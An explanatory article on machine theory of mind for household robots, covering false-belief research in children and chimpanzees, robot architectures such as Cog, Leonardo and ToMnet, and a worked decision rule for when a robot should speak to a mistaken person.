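# Machine Theory of Mind for Robots That Help People Who Have Not Seen Everything

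## What theory of mind means for a robot helper

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others, and to use them to explain and predict what they do. In machine theory of mind, a computer system infers a person's mental states, usually from what the person sees, says and does, and uses them to predict the person's behaviour. Robotics researchers want this because a robot that helps around a home will often have seen something that its human partner missed, and the partner will then act on outdated beliefs about the room.

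In a kitchen with two cupboards, Alice puts the tea in the left one and the coffee in the right one, then leaves. While she is out, Bob swaps the tea and coffee, and a household robot watches him do it. Alice comes back and opens the left cupboard.

To help Alice, the robot has to distinguish between the true scene, with coffee on the left and tea on the right; its own belief state, which is the set of things it takes to be true of the scene; and its estimate of Alice's belief state, in which the tea is still on the left. The robot can make sense of what Alice is doing only by using this estimate. She probably wants tea, but a robot that looked only at the true scene would conclude that she wants coffee.

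The robot's belief state is separate from the true scene, even though the two agree in this story. They can differ because a camera can misread a label, and Bob can also move things while the robot is elsewhere.

| What happened | True scene (left / right) | Robot's belief state | Robot's estimate of Alice's belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob swaps the jars while Alice is out and the robot watches | coffee / tea | coffee / tea | tea / coffee |
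| Bob swaps them in front of both | coffee / tea | coffee / tea | coffee / tea |
| Bob swaps them while both are out | coffee / tea | tea / coffee | tea / coffee |
| Bob swaps them while only the robot watches, then swaps them back after it has gone | tea / coffee | coffee / tea | tea / coffee |

In the bottom row, Alice is right and the robot is wrong, so a robot that treats its own belief state as the truth will wrongly "correct" her. The table leaves out another kind of failure. Because the robot cannot observe Alice's beliefs directly, its estimate of them can be wrong. If Bob sent her a message about the swap, the estimate in the top row is wrong, and the robot may have no evidence of this until she reaches for the other door.

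### The chimpanzee question

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, which they defined as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. Both reasons apply to robots, since a robot's sensors can't detect a person's beliefs, but the robot can infer them to predict what the person will do.

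Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her short videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay too far outside the bars or sat behind a box. They froze each tape for its last five seconds and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, where the man had to unload heavy cement blocks from the box before he could move it. In later tapes, Sarah chose the key when the man was locked in a cage and the burning paper wick when he shivered beside a heater that had gone out.

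Premack and Woodruff preferred the reading that Sarah credited the man with a purpose (he wants the bananas) and with knowledge (he knows how to get them). They also took seriously the possibility that she might have been completing sequences she already knew, or choosing what she would do in the man's place. They called this last reading "empathy" and described it as a theory of mind restricted to purpose. Their one good piece of evidence against it was that Sarah chose the good outcome eight times out of eight when the actor was her favourite trainer, but only twice out of eight when he was a man for whom she showed no affection.

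Still, none of these tests required Sarah to attribute to anyone a belief she did not share. To test whether she expected different people to know different things, Premack and Woodruff showed her an adult and a four-year-old girl at the same six tasks. She chose the correct photograph equally often for both, and the researchers judged the result indeterminate. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, apes and monkeys understand what others want and whether others know something, but it remains doubtful that they understand false beliefs.

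In the kitchen, the robot can use goal inference, which is working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do, to conclude that Alice wants a hot drink. To tell which drink she wants, it also needs to know where she thinks the jars are.

### The false-belief task

A false belief is a belief that does not match the world. Bloom and German (2000) explain why false beliefs test theory of mind better than true ones. Someone who predicts that a person will look for chocolate where it really is may be thinking only about the chocolate. If the person has a false belief about where it is, thinking about the person leads to a different prediction than thinking only about the chocolate.

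Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested this with children in 1983. In the best-known version of their experiment, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and leaves, and his mother moves it to a green box while he is away. The children are asked where Maxi will look for it. Each child followed two such stories. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable (an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations), none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place both times, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of the failure, since the four- to six-year-olds who failed had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases.

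Wimmer and Perner then continued the stories, with the character wanting either to tell a friend truthfully where the object was or to deceive a rival. Of the children who had got the first question right, 85% also saw that he would send his friend to the old place and his rival to the new one. An honest person with a false belief can therefore give false information. If Bob's guest asked Alice, she would sincerely say that the tea is on the left, and a robot that relied on her answer would be worse off than before.

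In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted the story out with two dolls in a study of autistic children, and this version became the standard one. Sally puts a toy in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to her own box. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the three questions the child is then asked: where Sally will look, where the toy really is, and where it was at the beginning. The last two are controls that help identify a child who answers the first correctly by luck or has lost track of the story.

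The kitchen scenario is a Sally-Anne test with one important change for a helper. Sally returns to an empty basket, so her mistake is obvious at once, but Alice's cupboard contains a jar of something a person might well want at that hour. An observer who had not tracked Alice's belief would not notice anything wrong.

Researchers still disagree about what passing the task shows. On the standard view, a child who passes, typically from about age four, represents another person's representation of the world. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues argue in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* that children of four to six instead use a shortcut. They assume that someone who did not see what happened does not know, and that someone who does not know will get it wrong. With two cupboards, the shortcut gives the right answer because there is only one wrong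 door for Alice to open, but with three it cannot predict which wrong door she will choose. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that children do not reliably understand false beliefs until they are six or seven, and that only tasks with more than two locations require that understanding.

The shortcut also makes an odd prediction about people whose beliefs are true. Suppose Alice watches Bob swap the jars, steps out for a minute and returns to two closed doors. She knows where the tea is, but because she cannot see it now, the shortcut implies that she does not know and will open the wrong cupboard. Children from about four to eight or ten do often make this mistake, but *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) suggests that they are merely confused by a question with so obvious an answer. The study tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the key condition,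 one story included both a character who had seen the move and one who had not. The children were right about both characters, which they could not have been if they were using the shortcut.

Fabricius replied in 2026 that the result depended on the older children, because the four-and-a-half-year-olds averaged 0.55, no better than chance, while the seven-and-a-half-year-olds averaged 0.90. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answered that those averages include children who fail false-belief tasks. Among those who pass, every age group got at least 75% right. This seems the better analysis, although Rakoczy and Schidelko concede that it is formally exploratory because they had not spelled out the logic of that condition when they registered the study.

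Whichever side of the debate is right, it offers a lesson for robot designers. A test with two cupboards and an absent Alice cannot distinguish a robot that tracks her beliefs from one that assumes every absent person is mistaken. The second robot will bother Alice with needless corrections each time she leaves the room. Adding a third cupboard and a case where Alice is right would reveal the difference.

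The task ends when the child points, so even a robot that truly passes has only answered a question. A helper must also work out what Alice wants, given what she believes, and then choose whether to speak up, fetch the tea or leave her alone. Help she has not asked for is called proactive assistance. A system that can answer a question about Alice's belief may not use that answer when it acts. For example, it could say "the left one" when someone asks where Alice will look for her tea, then see her at the left cupboard a moment later and hand her the coffee.

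### Ignorance, orders of belief and lines of sight

Ignorance means having no belief about something, as distinct from having a wrong one. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) illustrate both with Cinderella, who does not know that her fairy godmother is about to arrive and falsely believes that she will spend another evening mending clothes. Alice likewise does not know about the swap, so she has a false belief about the tea. Bob's guest, who has never set foot in the kitchen, is ignorant about the tea but has no false belief about it. The guest will ask, or try doors in no particular order, while Alice will go straight to the left cupboard, confident that she has no need to ask. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children in most of the places studied understand ignorance before they understand false belief.

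Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. The robot's estimate that Alice thinks the tea is on the left is first-order belief attribution. Its estimate of what Alice thinks somebody else believes, the robot included, is second-order. Some robotics papers start counting at the robot's own belief, so they call the estimate of Alice's belief "second-order", which makes their claims sound a step more ambitious than they are. Second-order attribution can be useful in a kitchen. If Alice believes that the robot watched the cupboards the whole time, she may take its silence as a sign that nothing has changed. Premack and Woodruff put the limit for people at about four layers before we become uncomfortable.

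All of this arises from partial observability, which means that an agent can perceive only part of the scene at any time. Alice can't see the cupboards from the hallway, and in the kitchen she sees only two closed doors. The robot has the same limitation, and it may miss the swap if Bob stands between it and the shelves. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment built around this condition. Observers see a map of a campus where someone is walking to lunch at one of several food trucks, with grey shading over whatever the walker cannot currently see. From the walker's path alone, they have to judge which truck the walker likes best and where the walker thought it was parked.

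Visual perspective taking is working out what another agent can see from where that agent stands and looks. Psychologists divide it into two levels, and *Visual perspective-taking ability in 7- and 12-month-old infants* gives the usual definitions. Level 1 is inferring whether another person can see an object, and level 2 is inferring whether that person sees it differently from oneself. The robot needs level 1 to work out that an open cupboard door hides the tea from Alice. If they can both see a jar but its label faces the robot, the robot needs level 2 to work out that Alice sees only the blank back.

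Neither level of perspective taking is enough by itself to work out what someone believes. When Alice returns to the closed doors, a robot using perspective taking can correctly work out that she sees neither jar, but her belief about the tea comes from what she saw before she left. The robot therefore needs to remember what she could see and when, and it must not update that record when the jars are moved while she is away.

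### How the idea entered robotics

Brian Scassellati's early and influential *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (2002), written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used two psychological accounts of how children acquire theory of mind as designs for a robot. Leslie's account has separate mechanisms for the mechanics of objects, the goals of agents and the beliefs of agents. Baron-Cohen's starts with detectors for self-propelled motion and for eyes, adds a mechanism for shared attention, and then one for understanding beliefs. Both accounts appeal to engineers because they break a vague ability into parts they can build and test.

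The robot was Cog, a humanoid upper body with two cameras in each eye. In the conference version of the paper, from 2000, Scassellati reported that Cog could pick out faces by skin colour, movement and patterns of light and dark, turn towards them and zoom in on the eyes. He was still developing its ability to tell living things from objects by the way they move, and planned to have it follow a person's gaze to its target. Attributing beliefs to people was even further off. Cog had only the most basic skills needed for theory of mind, and Scassellati acknowledged that much more work remained.

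Later that decade another MIT robot, Leonardo, did track people's false beliefs. A different line of research began in 2018 with ToMnet, a neural network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to predict simulated agents' behavior from their past movements. Mao and colleagues describe its version of the Sally-Anne test, which takes place on a grid. While an agent that prefers a blue object makes a detour, the object swaps places with another, and the network has to predict where the agent will head next. The results were impressive, but Mao and colleagues relay a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. A baby would have to take in about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to see that many by that age.

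By the end of the 2010s, many such designs could track false beliefs, but few used them to help. In *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics*, Bianco and Ognibene (2019) compared seven architectures, including ToMnet, and credited six with handling false beliefs but only two with proactive behaviour. The count of six may be too high, since they describe one of those architectures as limited to understanding intentions. None of the seven sought information it lacked. One assumed that the robot perceives its surroundings almost perfectly and knows the objects in advance, and ToMnet had access to the states and actions of every agent it observed. Under assumptions like these, the robot's belief state always matches the true scene, so the case where Alice is right and the robot is wrong never arises.

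## How an unseen change leads to the wrong help

Bob's swap does little harm by itself. Without a robot, Alice would open the left cupboard, find coffee, and try the other door. A robot that understood what she had missed could save her that trouble, but one that misunderstood it could leave her worse off than if she were alone. It could misread what she wants, help her with a plan that cannot work, or follow an instruction based on her outdated belief. It could also stay silent when speaking up would save her a search, or tell her things she already knows or does not need.

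### Misreading the goal

A robot that assumes Alice knows everything it knows will conclude that she wants coffee when she opens the left cupboard. How bad this mistake is depends on how likely it is that she saw the swap, perhaps through the doorway. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that tea and coffee are equally likely goals, and that people open the cupboard they believe holds what they want 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, they absent-mindedly open the wrong one. Call the chance that Alice saw the swap q. If she saw it, she believes that the tea is on the right, and she would open the left cupboard for tea only 10% of the time. If she missed it, she would open the left cupboard for tea 90% of the time. So if she wants tea, the chance that she opens the left cupboard is

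0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q.

If she wants coffee, the two percentages change places and the chance is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

Bayes' rule then gives the chance that she wants tea, now that she has opened the left cupboard:

0.5(0.9 − 0.8q) / [0.5(0.9 − 0.8q) + 0.5(0.1 + 0.8q)] = 0.9 − 0.8q.

The bottom line comes to 0.5 whatever q is, which is why the answer is so simple.

If the robot is sure that Alice missed the swap (q = 0), the chance that she wants tea is 0.9. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she saw the swap (q = 0.2), the chance that she wants tea falls to 0.74. A robot that assumes she knows what it knows is effectively setting q to 1, which lowers the chance to 0.1. It will be as confident that she wants coffee as the robot at q = 0 is that she wants tea, although both saw her do the same thing.

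At q = 0.2, these are the chances of each combination once she has opened the left cupboard:

| | Alice missed the swap | Alice saw the swap |
|---|---|---|
| She wants tea | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| She wants coffee | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The left column adds up to 0.8, the same probability that Alice had missed the swap as before she touched the door. The robot has learned nothing about whether she saw the swap, because a tea drinker who missed it and a coffee drinker who saw it would both go left. If the robot knew that Alice never drinks coffee, the same movement would be strong evidence that she had missed the swap. An observer needs to know something about a person's beliefs to infer their goal from an action, and something about their goal to infer their beliefs.

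Researchers call this kind of reasoning inverse planning. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes an observer who models someone as a rational planner and works back from their actions to their goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a version that infers preferences and beliefs together. In one example, someone takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. If she probably thought the shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles and was heading there first, but if she knew it was closed, the route gives no information about whether she likes them.

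Evans and colleagues warn that models that treat systematic errors, such as false beliefs, as random noise risk getting people's preferences wrong. For a household robot, the mistake could last well beyond one morning. If the robot records Alice's trip to the left cupboard as a preference for coffee, it may make coffee for her the next day.

### Plans that cannot work and instructions that are out of date

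A robot can infer a person's goal correctly and still plan the wrong help. It may use Alice's beliefs to work out that she wants tea, then keep relying on those beliefs when it plans, and so hold the left door open for her. It should use Alice's beliefs to infer her goal, but its own beliefs to plan how to help.

Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, designed the robot Leonardo to make this switch. In their example, a man tries to unlock box A because he believes it contains cookies. The robot saw the cookies go into box B and knows that box A now contains chips. It uses the man's beliefs to infer that he wants cookies, then uses its own beliefs to choose between unlocking box B and giving him a bag of cookies from a dispenser. Without the switch, it would unlock box A and get him to the chips faster. The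 example's caption mistakenly ends with the robot dispensing chips, which shows how easy it is to mix up the two sets of beliefs.

Breazeal and colleagues also found that people sometimes get this wrong. Of 20 people asked to help a partner who had missed such a swap, three handed over the wrong item. In another task, four of the 20 gave the wrong item to a partner who had watched the swap and was opening the correct box. These numbers are too small to attribute the errors to false beliefs, since two people made the same mistake when nothing had moved. But some participants said they struggled to remember where the food was and what each partner believed about it.

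A person can also give the robot the plan as an instruction. Suppose Alice has her hands in the sink and says, "Pass me the jar from the left cupboard, please." If the robot does exactly as she asks, she will get coffee.

Current robot planners are poor at questioning instructions, even when the problem is in plain view. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models (AI models that take in images and text and produce text) 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some referred to objects that were not in the picture. Others, such as an order to turn off a monitor that was already off, rested on a false premise. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them, and a Gemini model built for robotics on only 16.5%. Models in the GPT-5.4 family held back less often when they reasoned more, perhaps because reasoning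 helped them think of workarounds.

Telling the models they were allowed to hold back, and showing them examples, raised the robotics model's rate to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. This doesn't show that the problem is easy to fix, because every instruction in the set called for holding back, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Alice's request is also harder than these. The left cupboard exists and has a jar in it, so a photograph of the kitchen would show nothing wrong. The robot can notice the problem only if it remembers that the tea used to be there and realises that this is why she said "left". Yeke and colleagues used single images and left out changes over time, so even a perfect score on their test would not show that a robot could do this. Refusing would not help Alice much anyway, because she wants the tea.

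### Saying too little and saying too much

A robot can cause a false belief by doing helpful work that a person doesn't see. In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami describe a robot and a person cooking pasta together. While the person fetches the pasta from the next room, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. When she comes back, she can see that the stove is on, but she can't see that the water is salted and may well add more salt. The robot could prevent this by telling her it has already salted the water.

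A robot's help can also be wasted if the person doesn't know about it. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a hypothetical rescue commander who needs a medkit and would have to search every room on the floor for it. A robot that knows where the medkit is puts it in a wagon and takes it to room E, where the robot was already delivering a fire extinguisher. The commander didn't ask for help and has no reason to expect any, so she would still search just as long if the robot only delivered the medkit. The robot therefore shows her what is in the wagon before taking it to room E.

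A robot could avoid staying silent by telling people everything they are missing, but this can be more than they need to hear. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) includes such a rule for a computer system that works alongside people in a room. Whenever the system believes something and believes that a person thinks the opposite, or has no belief about it, it informs them. In a busy house, a robot with this rule would tell Alice about every spoon, shoe and charger that had moved since breakfast. If it underestimated what she had seen, she would already know much of what it told her.

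Car makers have already had to deal with this problem. *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange, 2021) gives the example of a car's blind-spot assistant, which assumes that the driver cannot see a vehicle in a certain area. That vehicle is irrelevant while the driver stays in lane, but it matters enough to justify an audible alarm once the driver signals a lane change.

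Even when a robot knows that someone has a false belief, correcting it can be a mistake. *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation* (Buehler and Weisswange, 2020) gives two examples. In the first, a person walks towards a door without knowing that it is closed. Her next step will bring it into view, so a warning would only interrupt her. In the second, she is wrong about where her destination is and also doesn't know whether a door on the short route is open. If a helper immediately tells her the true destination but not that the door is closed, she will go to check the door and do worse than if the helper had said nothing.

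### A rule for speaking

Whether to speak comes down to comparing the time a remark is likely to save with the time it takes. Suppose the cupboards are so crowded that Alice would rummage for 60 seconds before she gave up on the left one, and that telling her about the swap would interrupt her for 5 seconds. The interruption costs 5 seconds whether or not she needed it. The remark saves 60 seconds only if she is in error about the jars and the error matters to what she is doing. The robot should therefore speak when

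60 × (chance of error) × (chance that it matters) > 5,

which means that the two chances multiplied together must exceed 1/12, or about 0.083. The chance that it matters is the chance given that she is in error, so the robot can multiply the two even though they may be related.

Alice walks into the kitchen talking on her phone. The robot estimates a 0.8 chance that she missed the swap and a 0.05 chance that she has come for a drink. Multiplying these gives 0.04, which is below 1/12. Telling her would save 2.4 seconds on average but take 5, so the robot should keep quiet.

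Then she hangs up and opens the left cupboard. The chance that she is mistaken is still 0.8, but if she is, there is now a 0.9 chance that she wants tea and is looking in the wrong place. The product is 0.72, as in the table above. A remark would save about 43 seconds on average, so the robot should speak.

The answer depends on how long the search would take. In a tidy kitchen, where Alice would see the coffee and try the other door within 6 seconds, the product would have to exceed 5/6, and 0.72 is not enough. In the story as first told, with two cupboards and one jar in each, the best help may be to say nothing. A signal that took less of her attention would be worth using at a lower probability. If a small light on the right-hand door took half a second of her attention, it would be worth using at 1 chance in 120 when the search takes a minute.

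Buehler and colleagues use the same kind of rule in a sushi-making task. They count an interruption as equal to 1.5 task actions, so the robot should speak only if it expects to save more than that. This figure is also assumed, and real interruptions vary in how disruptive they are. Taking five seconds of Alice's attention is more disruptive when she is draining hot pasta than when she is waiting for the kettle. Robots can use decision models to work out such trade-offs over many steps.

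The rule also assumes the robot is right about the jars. If Bob has swapped them back, a correction will start a search instead of ending one. When both searches would last a minute, the robot should take the chance that its remark would help her, subtract the chance that it would mislead her, and compare the result with 1/12.

### What the helper has to be able to do

Each of the inputs to these calculations has to come from somewhere. To supply them and act on the result, a robot helper needs seven abilities:

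1. It must remember the scene, including where things used to be. Without the old location of the tea, it cannot work out what Alice believes or why she said "left".
2. It must estimate what the person saw. In the calculation above, this estimate is q.
3. It must infer the goal within the person's beliefs, or it will hand Alice the coffee.
4. It must judge which of her errors are relevant to what she is doing.
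5. It must choose between telling her something and doing something for her.
6. It must time the help.
7. It must carry its uncertainty through every step. If it rounds a 74% chance of tea up to a certainty at the third step, it can't weigh the risk of a wrong jar at the fifth.

Favier and colleagues offer a precise test for whether a false belief is relevant. The robot predicts what the person is likely to do next given her own beliefs, and again given the robot's. If the actions or their effects differ, the false belief is relevant. A false belief about tea is therefore relevant when Alice wants tea, but not when she wants a glass of water. The test does not cover whether the difference is bad for the person, which they leave for future work. This matters because a person can do better without a correction, as the walker did.

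*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) takes a more practical approach. Its robot first lists the objects whose locations the person is wrong about, then uses a language model to pick out the ones that matter for the current activity. In *GOMA*, Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that the robot should correct only the beliefs that bear on the goal, because getting a person and a robot to agree about everything in a house is extremely difficult.

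Whether the robot should tell the person or act for them depends partly on how sure it is of their goal. At q = 0.2, a robot that hands Alice the tea will be wrong 26% of the time. If it instead says "Bob swapped the tea and coffee", that is true whichever drink she wants, and she can get the drink herself. Telling is therefore safer when the goal is in doubt, while acting is better when the goal is clear and the person can't easily reach the object. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes wheelchair users and children among the people its simulated robot helps.

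A robot does not always have to tell the person about a change. Favier and colleagues have their robot wait to salt the water until the person is back in the kitchen to see it, so she never forms the false belief. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) instead describes a case where the robot can skip a message because the person is about to see the change for herself.

The hardest timing question is whether to speak early or wait for proof that someone needs help. Zhang and colleagues favour waiting. In their example, the robot knows David is wrong about where an apple is, but stays silent until his mistake stops him finding it. The robot then takes the apple out of the refrigerator and gives it to him. By then the robot knows he needs help, but he has already lost some time.

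In the kitchen example, whether the robot should speak at once or wait depends on p, the chance that Alice is about to spend 60 seconds searching. Speaking at once gains 60p − 5 seconds on average. If the robot needs to watch her rummage for 20 seconds to be sure that she is stuck, waiting gains 35p, since the robot speaks only when she needs it and then saves 40 seconds and loses 5. Speaking at once is therefore better when p is above 0.2, and waiting is better below that. The simple rule put the threshold at 1/12 because it ignored the option of speaking later. The robot should speak at once when Alice is at the left cupboard, where p is 0.72, but wait and watch when she walks in on the phone.

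That comparison treats every mistake as only a waste of time, but some are dangerous. Buehler and Weisswange would have the helper speak early if a possible false belief could lead to a very bad action, even while the person is still doing everything right. For example, if Bob had put drain cleaner in the old tea jar, the robot should warn Alice without waiting for her to get stuck.

### When Alice's beliefs about the robot matter

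All the calculations so far use only first-order belief attribution. This is enough to infer that she wants tea, to fetch it and to judge whether the swap is worth mentioning. It is also enough for the pasta and the medkit, even though the person is mistaken about something the robot did, because salt in the water and a medkit in room E are still facts about the world.

Buehler and Weisswange's "second level" inference is also first-order in this sense. The reasoning in Ying and colleagues' work is first-order too. They stop at two levels because people rarely reason beyond two, and their second level is the robot's estimate of the person's belief about the scene.

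The robot needs second-order attribution when Alice's next move depends on what she thinks the robot knows or intends. For example, she may take its silence as a sign that nothing has changed. Everyone in the room knows that the system in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* follows the always-inform rule, so if it says nothing, they can conclude that it knows of nothing they have missed. Alice can't conclude this from the silence of a robot that speaks only when it's worth 5 seconds of her time.

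Whether Alice asks the robot also depends on what she thinks it knows. In *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024), the person realises that the robot may have acted while she was away, and she knows that it can tell what happened even though she can't. The planner therefore prepares for her to ask and for the robot to inform her first. A robot that knows Alice will ask about the salt can safely wait for her to ask, but she won't ask if she thinks the robot was out of the room too.

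People may also look for the reason behind a remark. Buehler and Weisswange return to the walker who is wrong about her destination and suggest telling her only that the door is closed. If she wonders why the helper mentioned that door, she can work out that it must be on her way, and so where she is supposed to go. The remark then corrects her beliefs about both the door and the destination. Otherwise, she learns only about the door and keeps heading for the wrong place. Buehler and Weisswange left this reasoning out of their model because it would add complexity and make misunderstandings more likely.

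Announcing a plan can mislead others if the plan then fails. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023), an agent called Alpha tells its team that it is moving to Room 8, which turns out to be unreachable. Its teammate Charlie may then assume that Alpha knows what is in the room. A household robot could mislead Alice in the same way if it said it would check the right-hand cupboard and then found the door stuck. The robot has no false belief about the cupboard, and perhaps Alice does not either, but she will wait for an answer it does not have unless it tells her that it could not open the door.

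## How children and adults help a mistaken partner

Toddlers seem able to help someone who holds a false belief years before they pass the false-belief task, though psychologists disagree about how they do it. Adults succeed at this kind of helping most of the time.

### The toy-swapping game

*Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) describes a game designed for children too young to answer questions about beliefs. A man shows the child a toy caterpillar and puts it in one of two boxes. A woman then moves it to the other box and locks both lids with wooden pins, which she has already taught the child to remove. The man goes to the first box, now empty, and tugs twice at the lid. When it doesn't open, he sits back looking puzzled and looks at the floor or the child, never at either box. The child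 can then open a box for him.

For half of the children, the man had gone out to fetch his keys and missed the move. For the other half, he stayed and watched, murmuring "Aha" at each step. But he looked down to tie his shoes whenever the woman put in a pin, so he could still be puzzled by the stuck lid.

The man tugs at the same lid whether or not he saw the caterpillar being moved, but the right help differs. If he missed the move, he presumably wants the caterpillar, so the child should get it from the other box. If he saw the move, he knows the box is empty and must want it open for some other reason, so the child should open it. A child would give the same help in both cases if they simply joined in with the man and opened the empty box, or thought only about the toy and fetched it.

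Among the 18-month-olds, 18 of 25 went to the box with the toy when the man had missed the move, compared with 4 of 25 when he had seen the move. Two-and-a-half-year-olds showed the same pattern. The 16-month-olds usually fetched the toy when he had missed the move, but were almost evenly split over what to do when he had seen it.

Some children also used words or pointing. Seven of the twelve two-and-a-half-year-olds whose partner had missed the move tried to tell him where the toy was, compared with only one of the other twelve.

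Helping is a new skill at this age, and 44 infants never helped. The main count of 100 infants excludes them and another 32 who helped only with a parent's assistance, although including the 32 changes the results little.

The game attracted attention because it involves deliberate action. According to Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, the psychologist Josef Perner holds that infants' grasp of false beliefs can guide where they look but not what they intentionally do. A toddler who fetches the caterpillar because of what the man believes would be a counterexample.

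### Attempts to repeat the result

*Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* (Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, 2017) tested 94 infants of about 18 months, but only in the half of the game where the adult doesn't see the toy being moved. Of these, 59 went to the toy, more than expected by chance. The result doesn't show whether they would have done the same for an adult who had seen the move.

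In *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues tested one group of children with an adult who had missed the toy being moved and another with an adult who had seen it. Buttelmann visited their laboratory and checked videos of their procedure. Children in the first group fetched the toy for the adult, but so did more than half of the second group, most of whom seemed unsure what she wanted. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The p-value rises to 0.42 without the recounting of two children who opened the empty box first, apparently to show the adult that it was empty, and then fetched the toy.

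| Who ran the game | Age | Fetched the toy when the adult missed the move | Fetched the toy when the adult saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttelmann and colleagues | 2½ years | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Buttelmann and colleagues | 18 months | 18 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Buttelmann and colleagues | 16 months | 20 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Powell and colleagues | 17–20 months | 59 of 94 | not run |
| Priewasser and colleagues | 20–32 months | 13 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

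The clearest failure was Diane Poulin-Dubois's own, which she, Rakoczy and colleagues describe in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* She had infants play at a table because so many had dropped out of the original study when they had to walk to the boxes. Only 37% of the 41 infants whose partner had missed the move chose correctly. When she moved the boxes slightly further away, 58% did, which was still no better than chance.

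In *Invited Commentary*, Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate defend the early findings. They point to more than 30 published reports, using 11 methods, that found false-belief understanding in children aged 6 to 36 months. They suggest that differences in method explain the failures. At the table, for example, the boxes may have been so close that infants grabbed one on impulse. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues reply that the question is open, because the count leaves out unpublished failures and a few laboratories produced most of the successes. For one popular method, which measures how long infants look at a surprising event, Baillargeon and her former students wrote 11 of the 15 publications.

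In the toy-swapping game, the main problem is in the last column of the table. Toddlers usually fetch the toy for an adult who missed the move, but they may just like fetching toys. The evidence that they consider what the adult saw comes from the contrast with the other condition, and that contrast is much less stable.

Even a reliable contrast might show only that toddlers understand ignorance. Buttelmann and colleagues reject this reading, arguing that a child who thought the man had no idea where the toy was would have no reason to fetch it for him. Powell and colleagues disagree, because a child who sees the man pulling at boxes, and thinks he doesn't know where the toy is, might conclude that he is looking for it. Their objection seems right. In their looking-time experiments, 18-month-olds looked about equally long whichever box a mistaken adult reached into, as if they had no firm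 expectation of where she would search.

The distinction matters for Alice's robot, which cannot work out that she wants tea merely from knowing that she is unaware of the swap.

### Helping without thinking about beliefs

Priewasser and colleagues argue that toddlers may not be thinking about the adult's mind. On their account, which they call teleology, young children explain and choose actions by looking at the facts of a situation and what would make it better. If it starts to rain on a birthday cake, for example, a child can see that the cake would be better under a shelter and carry it there without considering what anybody wants or believes.

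The two versions of the toy-swapping game differ in more than what the man saw. In one, he is playing happily with the caterpillar and stops only to get his keys, and the woman then moves it sneakily, as though it belonged to him. In the other, he watches her move it and doesn't complain, as if he has finished with it. So in the first version, the child has good reason to think that things would go better if the man had his toy back, and corrects him when he tugs at the wrong box.

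To separate the two accounts, Priewasser and colleagues added a third box that had never held the toy, and had the adult tug at it. An adult who didn't see the toy being moved should still believe that it is in the first box. If children reason from her belief, they should conclude that she isn't trying to get the toy and help her open the third box. If they reason from her obvious interest in the toy, they should fetch it for her.

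When the adult had not watched the move, 18 of 26 children fetched the toy and 6 opened the third box. When the adult had watched it, 8 of 27 fetched the toy and 12 opened the third box. The researchers calculated that teleology predicted the first result about 18 times better than a coin toss, while the belief account predicted it over a thousand times worse.

Baillargeon and colleagues objected that the extra box made the game more complicated and that children were drawn to whichever box stood in the middle. The second objection is plausible, since 53% of all choices went to the middle box. When the third box was present but the adult still tugged at the first one, the original difference between conditions did not appear.

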